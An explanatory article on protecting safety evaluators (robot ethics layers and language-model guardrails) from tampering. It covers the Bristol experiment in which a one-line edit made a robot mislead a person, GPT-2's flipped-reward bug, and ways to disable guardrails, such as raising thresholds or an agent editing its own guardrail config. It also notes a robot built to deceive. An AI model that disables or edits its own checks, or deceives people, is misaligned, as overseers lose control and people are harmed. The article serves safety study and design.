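# Tamper resistance and edit access for safety evaluators in robots and language models

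## What safety evaluators do and who can edit them

A safety evaluator judges the actions or outputs that another component proposes, and allows, blocks or ranks them. In a robot, the evaluator is often an ethics layer, a controller module that predicts the outcomes of possible actions and scores them against rules. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the evaluator is called a guardrail. It is usually a classifier, a model that separates harmful text from harmless text. A guardrail checks what the user types, what the model answers, or the tool calls the model uses to send e-mail, run programs or steer a robot.

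Engineers do not fully trust the systems that safety evaluators guard, so they keep the evaluators separate. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users still find wordings that get round the training. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) points out that such training also mostly concerns text, not what a robot does in a particular room. A separate evaluator helps with these problems, but the safety of the whole system then depends on it, and somebody can edit its files, change its settings or switch it off.

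### From proposal to decision

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) begins its survey of ethics layers with the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force, gathered evidence about the situation, and checked the command and evidence against a constraint set, a stored list of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoed any command that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unmet.

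Later evaluators follow the same sequence. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes it for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. The evaluator suspends each tool call before it runs, computes the state the system would be in after the call, and checks that state against a policy. If the policy forbids the state, the evaluator blocks the call and returns feedback so that the agent can try something else. Otherwise, the tool runs and the system enters the computed state.

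Evaluators differ in how they turn a score into a decision. A selector scores every available action, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score:

a* = argmax q(a), over all actions a in the set A

A filter takes one proposal x at a time and allows it only if its risk score lies below a threshold t:

allow x if s(x) < t; otherwise block x

The consequence engine that Alan Winfield's group built at the Bristol Robotics Lab is a selector. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the engine simulates each option, including the likely movements of people nearby. It then measures how close the option brings humans to danger, how close it brings the robot to danger, and how close it brings the robot to its goal. A weighted sum turns the measurements into a single number, roughly

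q(a) = w₁H(a) + w₂R(a) + w₃G(a)

where H and R stand for the safety of humans and of the robot, and G for progress towards the goal. In this form the priority of people over errands sits in the size and the sign of w₁.

Dennis and Fisher report tests of a simulated care robot, a small humanoid called Nao, that had to choose among six actions, such as charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. Its evaluator, GenEth, scored the actions on features such as harm, benefit and respect for the patient's autonomy. GenEth compares actions two at a time by the differences between their scores and does not compute one overall q, but the scores still determine which action is chosen. With a pill due and the battery half full, GenEth should rank the reminder first.

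When a chatbot user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a filter's classifier might give the exchange a risk score of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.5, and the user gets the answer. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent might score 0.98, and the user gets a refusal.

The threshold affects money and convenience as well as safety, because a lower t stops more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tunes its filters against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In one test system, they chose the threshold at which the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Their final design runs all traffic through a classifier that uses little compute, and sends only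 the suspicious part to one that uses more. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%. People who run such a filter therefore have reasons to change t even if they intend no harm.

Some filters do more than allow or block. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) introduces SafeGate, which can also defer a command given to a robot. Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard, a guardrail for a robot that uses a language model as its planner. When the proposed plan breaks a rule, RoboGuard falls back on its own safety specification.

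### Edit access and input attacks

Edit access is the ability to change an evaluator's rules, code, weights, thresholds or settings, or whether it runs. An input attack uses the evaluator's inputs to get a wrong result from it, without changing any of these. The best-known input attack is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the safeguards.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists the capabilities that an attacker on a machine-learning system may have, and these divide fairly cleanly into those that allow only input attacks and those that give edit access. An attacker who can only send queries or alter the data that a deployed model receives is limited to input attacks, while one who controls the model's parameters or source code has edit access. Control over the training data falls in between, because the attacker never touches the finished evaluator but changes the weights that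 training produces, which has the effect of an early edit.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more an attacker can do by tampering with a model than by only crafting its inputs. The study tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model whose weights anyone can download. The model answered 70% of the test questions correctly before treatment and 26% after the method that scored best overall. The most effective of five input attacks raised this to 28%, while the most effective form of tampering with the model's weights or internal activations raised it to 66%. One method, TAR, limited the score after tampering to 36%, but the treated model struggled to write fluently. The experiment tampered with the guarded model rather than its guardrail,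 but a guardrail classifier also consists of weights, and the result gives no reason to expect those weights to resist tampering better.

A good record against input attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system resists edits. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack their final system for more than 1,700 hours, and none found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. But someone with edit access doesn't need a jailbreak. If the score is a probability, they can set the threshold t above 1 and let every exchange through, because the score never exceeds 1.

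The same holds where the protection comes with a mathematical proof. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under jailbreaks from over 92% to below 3%, and Ravichandran and colleagues prove that its last stage always returns a plan that satisfies the safety specification, whatever the planner proposed. But RoboGuard derives that specification from rules that a designer writes beforehand. If someone rewrites those rules, the robot may no longer be safe, even though the proof is still valid.

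### Editable parts and access holders

An evaluator offers several places to make a change.

| Part | What it does | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | State what the evaluator forbids or requires | An operator deletes a prohibition |
| Scoring code | Computes q(a) or s(x) | A programmer types a minus for a plus |
| Weights | Hold what a classifier has learned | An engineer retrains it on examples with false labels |
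| Threshold | Separates allowed from blocked | A manager has t raised to reduce complaints |
| Switch | Decides whether the evaluator runs | A support engineer turns checks off for one customer |
| Log | Records verdicts and changes | An intruder deletes one night's entries |

Small edits can have large effects. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a small change in the Bristol engine's code, even a typing error that leaves the program valid, could completely reverse the robot's priorities. The Bristol researchers reversed them by changing one line. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how much a threshold can matter. With the same weights, a classifier based on the language model BERT provably scored 55% of a modelled region of toxic text as harmful at one threshold and 100% at a more cautious one. An evaluator also cannot make up for a removed rule. *Agenra*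 (2026), which describes a checker for agents' tool calls with a mathematically verified core, concedes that the checker cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. It adds that if the address directory were compromised, the checker would approve the wrong recipient while following its rules correctly. The data that an evaluator looks up therefore need protection too.

Changing the log alters no verdict. It matters because the log is often the only place where anyone would notice the other edits.

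The maker of a system can edit its safety evaluator, since it writes the code and usually keeps a way to update it. The operator, such as a care home with a robot or a firm with a customer chatbot, often sets rules and thresholds. Users may have settings of their own. Support engineers get temporary access to repair faults, and company insiders may have far more access than their work requires. Intruders can take over the access of any of these people. More recently, AI agents that write code have also become possible editors. An agent that can write to the disk holding its guardrail's configuration has edit access, even if nobody meant to grant it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a design that guards against this by running the checker in a separate process, where the agent cannot modify the rules.

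Most of these holders have good reasons for their access, and a harmful edit may come from malice, a mistake or an openly adopted policy. The holders a protection has to stop depend on who relies on the evaluator. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) design a test environment for AI systems that regulators can inspect, and they treat the server's own operating system as untrusted. They also reject schemes that require the regulator to take the developer's word.

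### Anderson's three requirements

Security engineers dealt with a similar component half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how to let people with different security clearances share one computer. James Anderson thought the main threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. Such a user might modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security checks.

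Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which later writers shorten to "verifiable".

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, calls the need for tamper-proofing obvious and says it covers alteration by hand as well as by program. The system must invoke the monitor every time because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. If the monitor can't be verified, nobody can know that it works correctly or that the system always invokes it.

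An evaluator can fail to protect users even if no one has changed it. Suppose a company puts a guardrail on its chatbot's website, and a programmer later adds a mobile app that sends questions straight to the model. The guardrail's rules, weights and threshold are exactly as the safety team left them, and it still passes every test, but it doesn't check anything sent through the app.

Anderson found this fault in a real machine, the HIS 635 mainframe with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor because it was 200,000 or 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify. Several teams tried to break in and succeeded.

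Gaps of this kind persist. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for an operating system that checks AI agents' tool calls, first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through its checks. The paper withdrew the claim after a recount on the running system found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through the checks. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that instructions in an AI agent's prompt cannot serve as its monitor, because the model receives them in the same stream as the untrusted text they should control. The paper adds that moving the monitor outside the model is necessary but does not guarantee that it covers every path.

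Verifiability is the hardest of the three properties to achieve with a learned classifier. *Beyond Red-Teaming* examined three such classifiers, the largest with eight billion weights. Its method found points that the classifier would let through in every box-shaped region of harmful text it defined. A short list of fixed rules is much easier to check, though it covers fewer situations.

### Hashes and signatures

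Anderson's requirements describe what an evaluator should be like, but an engineer still has to check whether a running copy is the approved one. Two cryptographic tools help with this.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character produces a different string. Anyone who has kept the hash of the approved version can compute the hash of the running version and compare the two.

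A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

Hashes can also protect a log. *Causality Laundering* describes a log built as a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. Duddu and colleagues use a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that issues a signed hash of the code loaded into it.

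Neither a signature nor a hash shows whether a file is any good. A company can sign a guardrail with a badly chosen threshold, and the signature will still be valid. A hash also doesn't help if the person who altered the evaluator can replace the stored hash or the program that compares the hashes.

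## The robot experiment in which one changed line reversed the behaviour

Alan Winfield and his Bristol colleague Dieter Vanderelst ran the experiment in which a one-line edit reversed a robot's priorities. They described it first in a preprint, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), and then in a conference paper with the same title and method (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018). In 2014, a radio presenter had asked Winfield whether being able to make an ethical robot meant you could also make an unethical one. In his blog post *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, Winfield (2016) recalls that he knew the answer was yes but did not realise how easy it would be.

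Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes his group's early trials, in which a small robot left its own path to head off a second robot moving towards a danger zone. The first robot succeeded in every run. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, put a similar ethics layer on the 60 cm tall Nao robot. For the new experiment, they adapted that layer to a game.

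### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and takes bets on where it is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player who brings along a robot called Walter, whose X-ray vision reveals the ball. An ethical Walter points out the right cup and stops the player from picking a wrong one.

The laboratory version used two Nao robots and no cups. The robots stood in an arena of 3 by 2.5 m with a large white circle on the left of the floor and another on the right. The circles were response buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. A blue Nao played the assistant, and a red Nao stood in for the human player. Four overhead cameras tracked the robots' positions 30 times a second using reflective beads on their helmets, and a desktop computer used the positions to control the robots over WiFi.

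At the start of each trial, the researchers selected one button as correct and gave this information only to the assistant. They also fixed which button the player would head for first. Reaching the correct button counted as a reward and reaching the wrong one as a penalty. The player then set off while the assistant waited at its starting place without a goal. The player had no ethics layer and walked to its button unless the assistant pointed to the other one or blocked the way.

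### Generation, prediction and evaluation

The assistant's ethics layer ran about once a second, and each pass had three stages. The first stage, generation, listed five candidate actions:

- do nothing
- walk to the left button
- walk to the right button
- stay in place and point to the left button
- stay in place and point to the right button

The prediction stage then worked out where both robots would end up after each action. It took the player's goal to be the button at the smaller angle from the player's direction of movement. It then extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within 0.5 m of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because both ran an obstacle-avoidance program; otherwise, it predicted that each would reach its destination. When the assistant pointed to a button, the prediction stage assumed that the player would drop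 its own goal and walk to that button.

The evaluation stage received two predicted positions for each action, one for the player and one for the assistant. It scored both positions with the same formula:

q = 1/(1 + exp(−b(d − t)))

Here d is the final distance from the wrong button in metres. The constant b = 10 sets how steeply the score rises with distance, and t = 0.25 is the distance at which the score reaches one half. A robot that ends up on the wrong button has d = 0, which gives

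q = 1/(1 + exp(2.5)) ≈ 0.08

and a robot that ends up 2 m away from it gets

q = 1/(1 + exp(−17.5)) ≈ 1

Most of the rise happens close to the wrong button, and at half a metre the score is already 0.92. The 2017 paper used the same formula for the distance from a dangerous place. Vanderelst and Winfield say there that they chose the two constants arbitrarily and that other values led to similar results. The formula rewards only distance from the wrong button, but in a game with two buttons this has nearly the same effect as rewarding the robot for reaching the correct one.

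One line of code then combined the two scores for each action into a single total. If the highest and lowest totals differed by more than 0.2, the layer made the assistant carry out the action with the highest total.

### Three versions of the line

Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that computes the total. If q_h is the player's score and q_r the assistant's own score, the three versions are:

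- ethical robot: q = q_h
- competitive robot: q = q_r
- aggressive robot: q = −q_h

In terms of the Bristol engine's weighted sum, the ethical robot gives the human's safety a weight of 1 and everything else 0. The competitive robot instead gives its own safety a weight of 1 and everything else 0, and the aggressive robot gives the human's safety a weight of −1. A programmer can turn the ethical robot into the competitive one by replacing one variable with another, or into the aggressive one by adding a minus sign.

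The paper does not give the exact layout, so the distances here are illustrative. Suppose the buttons are 2 m apart, the assistant waits halfway between them and the player is walking towards the wrong one. The totals are then as follows.

| Assistant's action | Predicted result | Ethical | Competitive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Player reaches the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.9994 | −0.08 |
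| Walk to the correct button | Player reaches the wrong button, assistant the correct one | 0.08 | 1.0000 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | Assistant arrives first, player stops 0.5 m away | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | Player changes course and reaches the correct button | 1.00 | 0.9994 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | Player reaches the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.9994 | −0.08 |

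The ethical robot points to the correct button, the only action that gives the player a score of 1. The competitive robot walks to the correct button itself. Its advantage is tiny, because it would score 0.9994 by waiting a metre from the wrong button. For the aggressive robot, three actions tie for the highest total, −0.08, and one of them is doing nothing.

If the player heads for the correct button instead, four of the five actions leave the player with a score of about 1, and the fifth, pointing to the wrong button, lowers it to 0.08. The aggressive robot's minus sign turns these values into −1 and −0.08, so it points to the wrong button. The ethical robot has four nearly equal actions to choose from, including doing nothing. The competitive robot walks to the correct button as before.

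These totals don't always determine what the robot does, since several actions can tie and Vanderelst and Winfield give no rule for ties. The 0.2 margin doesn't help, because it is compared with the gap between the best and worst actions. In the ethical and aggressive versions, one pointing action always leads to a score of about 1 for the player and the other to 0.08, so that gap is always about 0.92 and the margin never stops the layer from intervening. The 2017 layer intervened only if the best action beat the next best by at least 0.2. Under that rule a tie would leave the robot standing still, but the competitive robot in the example would also stand still, because its best action leads by only 0.0006. The code would settle this, but the preprint has the placeholder "XXX" where the link should be, and the published version has no link.

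### What the robots did

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted the robots' paths in eighteen runs, all with the same code except for the one line. For each of the three versions of that line, the player first headed for the correct button in three runs and for the wrong one in the other three.

| Version | Player first heads for the correct button | Player first heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
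| Ethical | Assistant does nothing; player reaches the correct button | Assistant points to the correct button; player switches and reaches it |
| Competitive | Assistant walks to the correct button and blocks the player | Assistant walks to the correct button; player reaches the wrong one |
| Aggressive | Assistant points to the wrong button; player switches and reaches it | Assistant does nothing; player reaches the wrong button |

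The robot's behaviour matches the totals if it stays still whenever doing nothing ties for the best total. Winfield's blog post reads as if the competitive robot followed a mistaken player to the wrong button, but the plot labels show it walking to the correct one, as the formula predicts.

The aggressive robot gains nothing from what it does. It never approaches the correct button, and its only effect is to make the player lose. A bystander who did not know which button was correct could not tell it apart from the ethical robot, because both stand still when the player starts towards one button and point when the player starts towards the other.

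Three runs per case are enough to show that the edited program can do what its formula implies, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail, and the paper reports no failure rate. The choice of player matters more, because the player was a robot programmed to follow any pointing arm. The assistant's prediction stage assumed this behaviour, so the prediction about pointing was bound to come true.

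People are less obedient, particularly towards a robot whose advice has already cost them money. Suppose a player follows the advice with probability p and the layer takes this into account. When the player is heading for the correct button, pointing to the wrong one lowers the expected score from 1 to about 1 − 0.92p. Once p falls below about 0.22, the best and worst totals differ by less than 0.2, and the aggressive robot no longer intervenes. The ethical robot depends less on trust because, in the example, it can also walk to the wrong button and stand there, which gives the player a score of 0.92 even if the player ignores every gesture. This works in the arena because the red Nao stops for obstacles, but an adult would walk round a 60 cm robot.

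The task was also highly simplified. The assistant receives the right answer at the start and has only two places to go, and nobody suffers any actual loss. Vanderelst and Winfield write that Walter would need a model of the player's preferences and goals, but in the arena that model is only the assumption that the wrong button is bad. The richer evaluator in the 2017 paper combined the human's safety, the robot's own safety and whether the robot had obeyed an order, and it gave the human's safety priority when that was at risk. The shell game leaves out orders, and its ethical version also ignores the robot's own safety. A minus sign somewhere in the richer formula might make a robot behave erratically instead of working steadily against a person. The experiment did not test this, because the two researchers edited only the simpler evaluator.

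### Why help and harm use the same machinery

Vanderelst and Winfield call their own result "hardly surprising". A robot that helps someone has to predict what each of its actions will do to that person, and it has to rank the outcomes by how good they are for the person. But a ranking from best to worst also identifies the worst. In symbols,

argmax −q(a) = argmin q(a)

so a robot that maximises the negated score picks exactly the action that the original evaluator put last. The edit leaves the prediction stage alone, and the robot remains as good at foreseeing consequences as it was before.

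A care robot that has to persuade a patient to take her pills needs data on when she is likely to refuse, whose voice she trusts and what she forgets. Someone who wanted her to miss her doses would need the same data. Better data and predictions therefore make the robot more useful to her, but also more dangerous if someone edits it to work against her. Vanderelst and Winfield expect that ethical robots will eventually need a basic understanding of people's weaknesses, desires and emotions, and conclude that the scope for misuse will grow with that understanding.

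People usually have much less information about a robot than it has about them. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, points out that a care robot will probably contain a model of the elderly person it looks after, while she has no model of the robot, or a mistaken one. Even a crude model can be enough to mislead someone. The assistant in the shell game inferred the player's intentions from only a direction of movement. Winfield also cites an experiment by Gray and Breazeal in which a robot simulated its possible actions and how a person would perceive them, then chose actions that gave the person a false idea of what it was doing. Gray and Breazeal designed that robot to deceive, so nobody had to alter a helpful robot to make it deceptive.

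*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a similar reversal in a working drug-design program. A group took a generative model, which proposes new molecules, and inverted its scoring so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the new ones may be less toxic than predicted, but the case shows how easily someone can reverse such a search.

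The robot in Winfield's early trials rated outcomes from 0 for completely safe to 10 for very dangerous, and chose the action with the lowest combined rating. The equivalent edit would make it choose the action with the highest, so the reversal doesn't depend on changing a sign in a line that computes a total.

The preprint's abstract goes further and claims that the AI needed for an ethical robot can "always" be exploited to make unethical ones. Three versions of one program can't establish that, so the claim has to rest on the argument about rankings. That argument applies to robots that explicitly compare outcomes. It doesn't apply to something that is safe because of how it is built, such as the blunt plastic knife that airlines hand out, because the knife contains no ranking to reverse. Winfield uses the knife as an example of an object with ethics built in only implicitly.

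Readers of Winfield's blog post accepted the result but blamed the design, which put all of the robot's ethics into one small evaluator. One reader proposed several independent checks at different levels of the robot, so that an editor would have to find and change each one. For example, a separate processor could detect people nearby and cut power to the limbs if a pending movement would hurt someone. The same reader conceded that the ethics components might become as complex as the rest of the robot. Another reader suggested using a single evaluation to judge both whether an aim is good and whether an action achieves it. Inverting that evaluation would give the robot a bad aim but also make it choose ineffective means. This might protect against a stray minus sign, but it would not stop an editor who understood the program and inverted only the part that judges aims.

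In their 2017 paper on the Bristol design, Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that a designer could spread ethics across the whole controller, and that human brains probably work this way. They chose a single, separate evaluator because it can check behaviour just before the robot acts, and because engineers can examine it, and even verify it mathematically, without analysing everything else. This is close to James Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely. But if an engineer can easily find the decisive line in the evaluator, an attacker can find it too. Spreading the checks across the controller makes a one-line reversal less likely but makes the checks much harder to verify. In 2016 Winfield still thought that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, a view he came to doubt in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after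 all* (2018).

### Reaching the line

Vanderelst and Winfield edited a program they controlled, and a desktop computer in their own laboratory ran the experiment. They didn't have to steal a password, get past a lock or trick a robot into accepting false software. The one-line change therefore shows how small a harmful edit can be, but not how hard it is to get edit access.

The work needed to make the change depends on who makes it. A programmer at the manufacturer may only need to open a file, and could type a minus sign by accident without having to get past any protection. An outsider must first get into the robot or the system that sends it updates, and then find the right place in the program. One reader of Winfield's post doubted that this would be so easy in compiled code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Compiled code slows an intruder down, but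 less so if the design is public, and the 2017 paper links to its data and code. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest protections such as having the robot authenticate its rules with a secure server, but they did not build these protections or test whether an intruder could get past them.

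## Why an altered evaluator can be worse than none

Vanderelst and Winfield expected a determined intruder to get past any protection they could suggest, if necessary by stealing the keys. This changed their view of ethical robots. In the 2016 preprint they still advocated building them, as long as laws governed their use. In the published paper, they write that the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics raises "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars.

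### The argument in premises

In his 2018 post, Winfield describes several ways a robot's ethics could be corrupted. A manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits its customers, and he recalls the Volkswagen diesel scandal. A user or a support engineer could, by mistake or on purpose, choose settings that make the robot behave unacceptably. He worries most about an intruder who rewrites the rules for an entire fleet of driverless cars. He accepts that intruders can also hack cars without explicit ethics, but he thinks those cars are much harder to turn into weapons. He believes an ethical robot is "uniquely vulnerable" because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules.

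The argument has five premises:

1. An explicitly ethical robot predicts what its actions will do to people and ranks the outcomes.
2. A few rules control the ranking, so a small edit can reverse or redirect it.
3. No protection reliably keeps every intruder away from those rules.
4. A robot with altered ethics does more harm than a hacked robot that never had any.
5. The extra harm outweighs the good that the ethics layer does while it is intact.

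If all five are true, engineers should leave explicit ethics out of safety-critical robots.

The shell game supports the claims about prediction and small edits. The claim that no protection is reliable is plausible, but it also applies to the software that controls a car's brakes, so it isn't an objection to ethics layers in particular. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the last two premises, and Vanderelst and Winfield tested neither. Every version of their assistant had an ethics layer, and nobody tried to turn a robot without one against the player.

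To illustrate the last premise with invented numbers, suppose an ethics layer saves 20 lives a year across a fleet of cars, and a successful attack on it would kill 2,000 more people than an attack on the same cars without it. The layer is worth having if the yearly chance of a successful attack is below 20/2,000, or 1%. Vanderelst and Winfield don't estimate any of these quantities. The question is more pressing for a fleet because one edit can reach every car at once.

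### Disabling, inverting and retargeting

The harm an altered evaluator does depends on how it was altered. Disabling it stops it from running or makes the system ignore its verdicts. Inverting it leaves it running but makes it favour what it used to reject. Retargeting it makes it serve another aim or another party, as when the Bristol robot scored outcomes for itself instead of for the player.

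For example, a hospital robot might have to bring medicines to a ward while a patient with a walking frame is in the main corridor. The scores here are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Action | Harm score h | Task value v |
|---|---|---|
| Use the empty service corridor | 0 | 9 |
| Squeeze past the patient | 6 | 8 |
| Follow the patient at walking pace | 1 | 5 |
| Wait at the pharmacy, so that the medicines arrive late | 2 | 2 |
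| Drive into the patient | 10 | 0 |

The robot's planner proposes actions in order from highest task value to lowest. A filter allows any action with a harm score below 5, and the robot carries out the first action allowed. A selector ignores the planner's order and picks the action with the lowest harm score.

An inverted filter allows only actions that score 5 or more, and an inverted selector picks the action with the highest harm score. The retargeted selector in this example picks the action with the highest task value, as if a manager had decided that only prompt deliveries count. The next table shows the robot's action and its harm score, first with all five actions available and then with the service corridor closed.

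| Evaluator | Service corridor open | Service corridor closed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact filter or selector | Uses service corridor (0) | Follows patient (1) |
| Disabled filter | Uses service corridor (0) | Squeezes past (6) |
| Inverted filter | Squeezes past (6) | Squeezes past (6) |
| Inverted selector | Drives into patient (10) | Drives into patient (10) |
| Retargeted selector | Uses service corridor (0) | Squeezes past (6) |

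Disabling the filter leaves the robot unguarded. This makes no difference while the service corridor is open, because the planner's first choice is harmless anyway. The inverted filter is worse than none in this ordinary situation because it blocks the harmless route. Once the corridor closes, the planner's first choice is to squeeze past the patient, and the inverted filter does no more harm than a disabled one.

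Even when inverted, the filter never makes this robot drive into the patient, because the planner always proposes squeezing past first. The inverted selector, however, searches the whole list and immediately finds the most harmful action.

The inverted filter and the inverted selector are both still limited to the actions on the planner's list. If the list contained only the three actions with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the inverted filter would block all of them and the robot would stand still. The inverted selector would make it wait at the pharmacy. In the shell game, the aggressive robot could do no worse than mislead the player, because its list contained nothing more harmful.

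A language model that plans for an agent isn't limited to a fixed list of actions, so when a filter rejects one of its tool calls and returns feedback, the model tries something else. An inverted filter would reject one harmless call after another until the model might eventually propose a harmful one, which the filter would allow. If the planner keeps proposing new actions, an inverted filter can therefore have nearly the same effect as an inverted selector.

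Many selectors weigh harm against the task instead of looking at harm alone. With a weight w on harm, the score is

q = v − wh

and flipping the sign of the harm term gives

q = v + wh

The more weight the designer gives to safety, the more harm a flipped sign can do. With the service corridor closed, the intact robot follows the patient instead of squeezing past only if the safety weight w is above 0.6. A cautious designer might choose w = 3. If someone then flips the sign, driving into the patient scores 30 and squeezing past scores 26, so the robot drives into the patient. With w = 1, the altered robot would only squeeze past, which scores 14, while driving into the patient scores 10.

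The total damage also depends on how long the alteration lasts, and inverted evaluators are easier to notice than disabled ones. If someone inverted the Anthropic test filter that refused 0.1% of conversations, it would refuse the other 99.9%, and customers would complain within minutes. If someone disabled it, 999 conversations in 1,000 would look the same as before, so the fault might go unnoticed for months and do more total damage. Easy detection is less reassuring in a car, which can kill someone before anybody notices the fault.

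Retargeting can be just as hard to notice. In the example, the retargeted selector behaves perfectly until the service corridor closes and prompt delivery conflicts with the patient's safety. Retargeting may also not require an intruder, if the robot has the adjustable settings that worried Vanderelst and Winfield. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports experiments in which people could have a machine act dishonestly for them. About 25% did so when they had to state the exact rules the machine should follow, compared with between 50% and 85% using some other interfaces. Similarly, a manager who would never tell a robot to squeeze past patients might still turn up a setting for prompt delivery. Cheating in an experiment is very different from endangering a patient, though, so the percentages may not carry over to robots.

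### The flipped reward of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a programming error at OpenAI that inverted an evaluator. The team was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Human raters read four continuations of each passage and picked the best. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give a score r(x, y) to any continuation y of a passage x.

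Training then adjusted GPT-2 to earn a higher reward, which consisted of this score minus a penalty:

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y after x, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model does. The penalty grows as the model moves towards text that the original would rarely write. Its average is β times the KL divergence, so β sets its strength. The team needed the penalty because they asked the raters to judge style and relied on the original model to keep the text coherent. When they removed the penalty in a test with an automatic mood score, the model wrote strings of repeated words, such as "easily easily easily".

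While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They don't print the faulty code, and their description is easy to misread. If the bug had simply reversed both terms of the formula, training would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language, and the result should have been gibberish. They report that training pursued negative text while still holding the model close to natural language, which corresponds to

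R′ = −r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

The bug would produce this formula if it reversed the sign of all of R and then reversed the sign of the penalty again. The score changed sign, but the penalty still worked as the team had intended.

The mathematics of the penalty shows why the text stayed fluent. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible model for the correct reward as

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

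Reversing the score changes the exponent to −r(x, y)/β. The original probability ρ still multiplies the result, so text that the original model would almost never write remains very unlikely.

But the penalty still allowed fluent text that the raters would hate. In the sentiment experiments, the team adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near 10, measured in natural logarithms. If a model writes only the kind of text that the original wrote once in a hundred times, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For text that the original wrote once in 20,000 times, the divergence is 9.9, which is still within the target. If the faulty run had the same target, training could make the model write only a kind of text that the original rarely wrote.

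The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if the attitude was cheerful. Because the model was being rewarded for text that raters would score low, it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests giving raters something like the cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any of them stop the training.

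This supports Winfield's argument on one point. The bug turned an instruction meant to keep out the worst text into a description of what to produce, and the model remained fluent. If the bug had also damaged the model's fluency, the output would have been useless instead of offensive. No intruder was involved, so protection against outsiders would not have helped.

The effect lasts longer here than in the robot's case. A robot with an inverted selector behaves well again as soon as someone restores the line. The reward model scored text during training, and by the end the preference for explicit text was in GPT-2's own weights. Correcting the sign afterwards would not have changed those weights, so the team would have had to train GPT-2 again.

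### Hacking a robot without an ethics layer

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) respond directly to Vanderelst and Winfield in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. They object that many machines without ethical reasoning are also open to error and corruption, so leaving it out would not solve the problem. They add that ethical reasoning might make machines more resilient. They don't explain how, but the hospital robot suggests one way. If an intruder takes over the planner and makes it propose driving into the patient, an intact filter still blocks the action, so the intruder has to break into two components instead of one.

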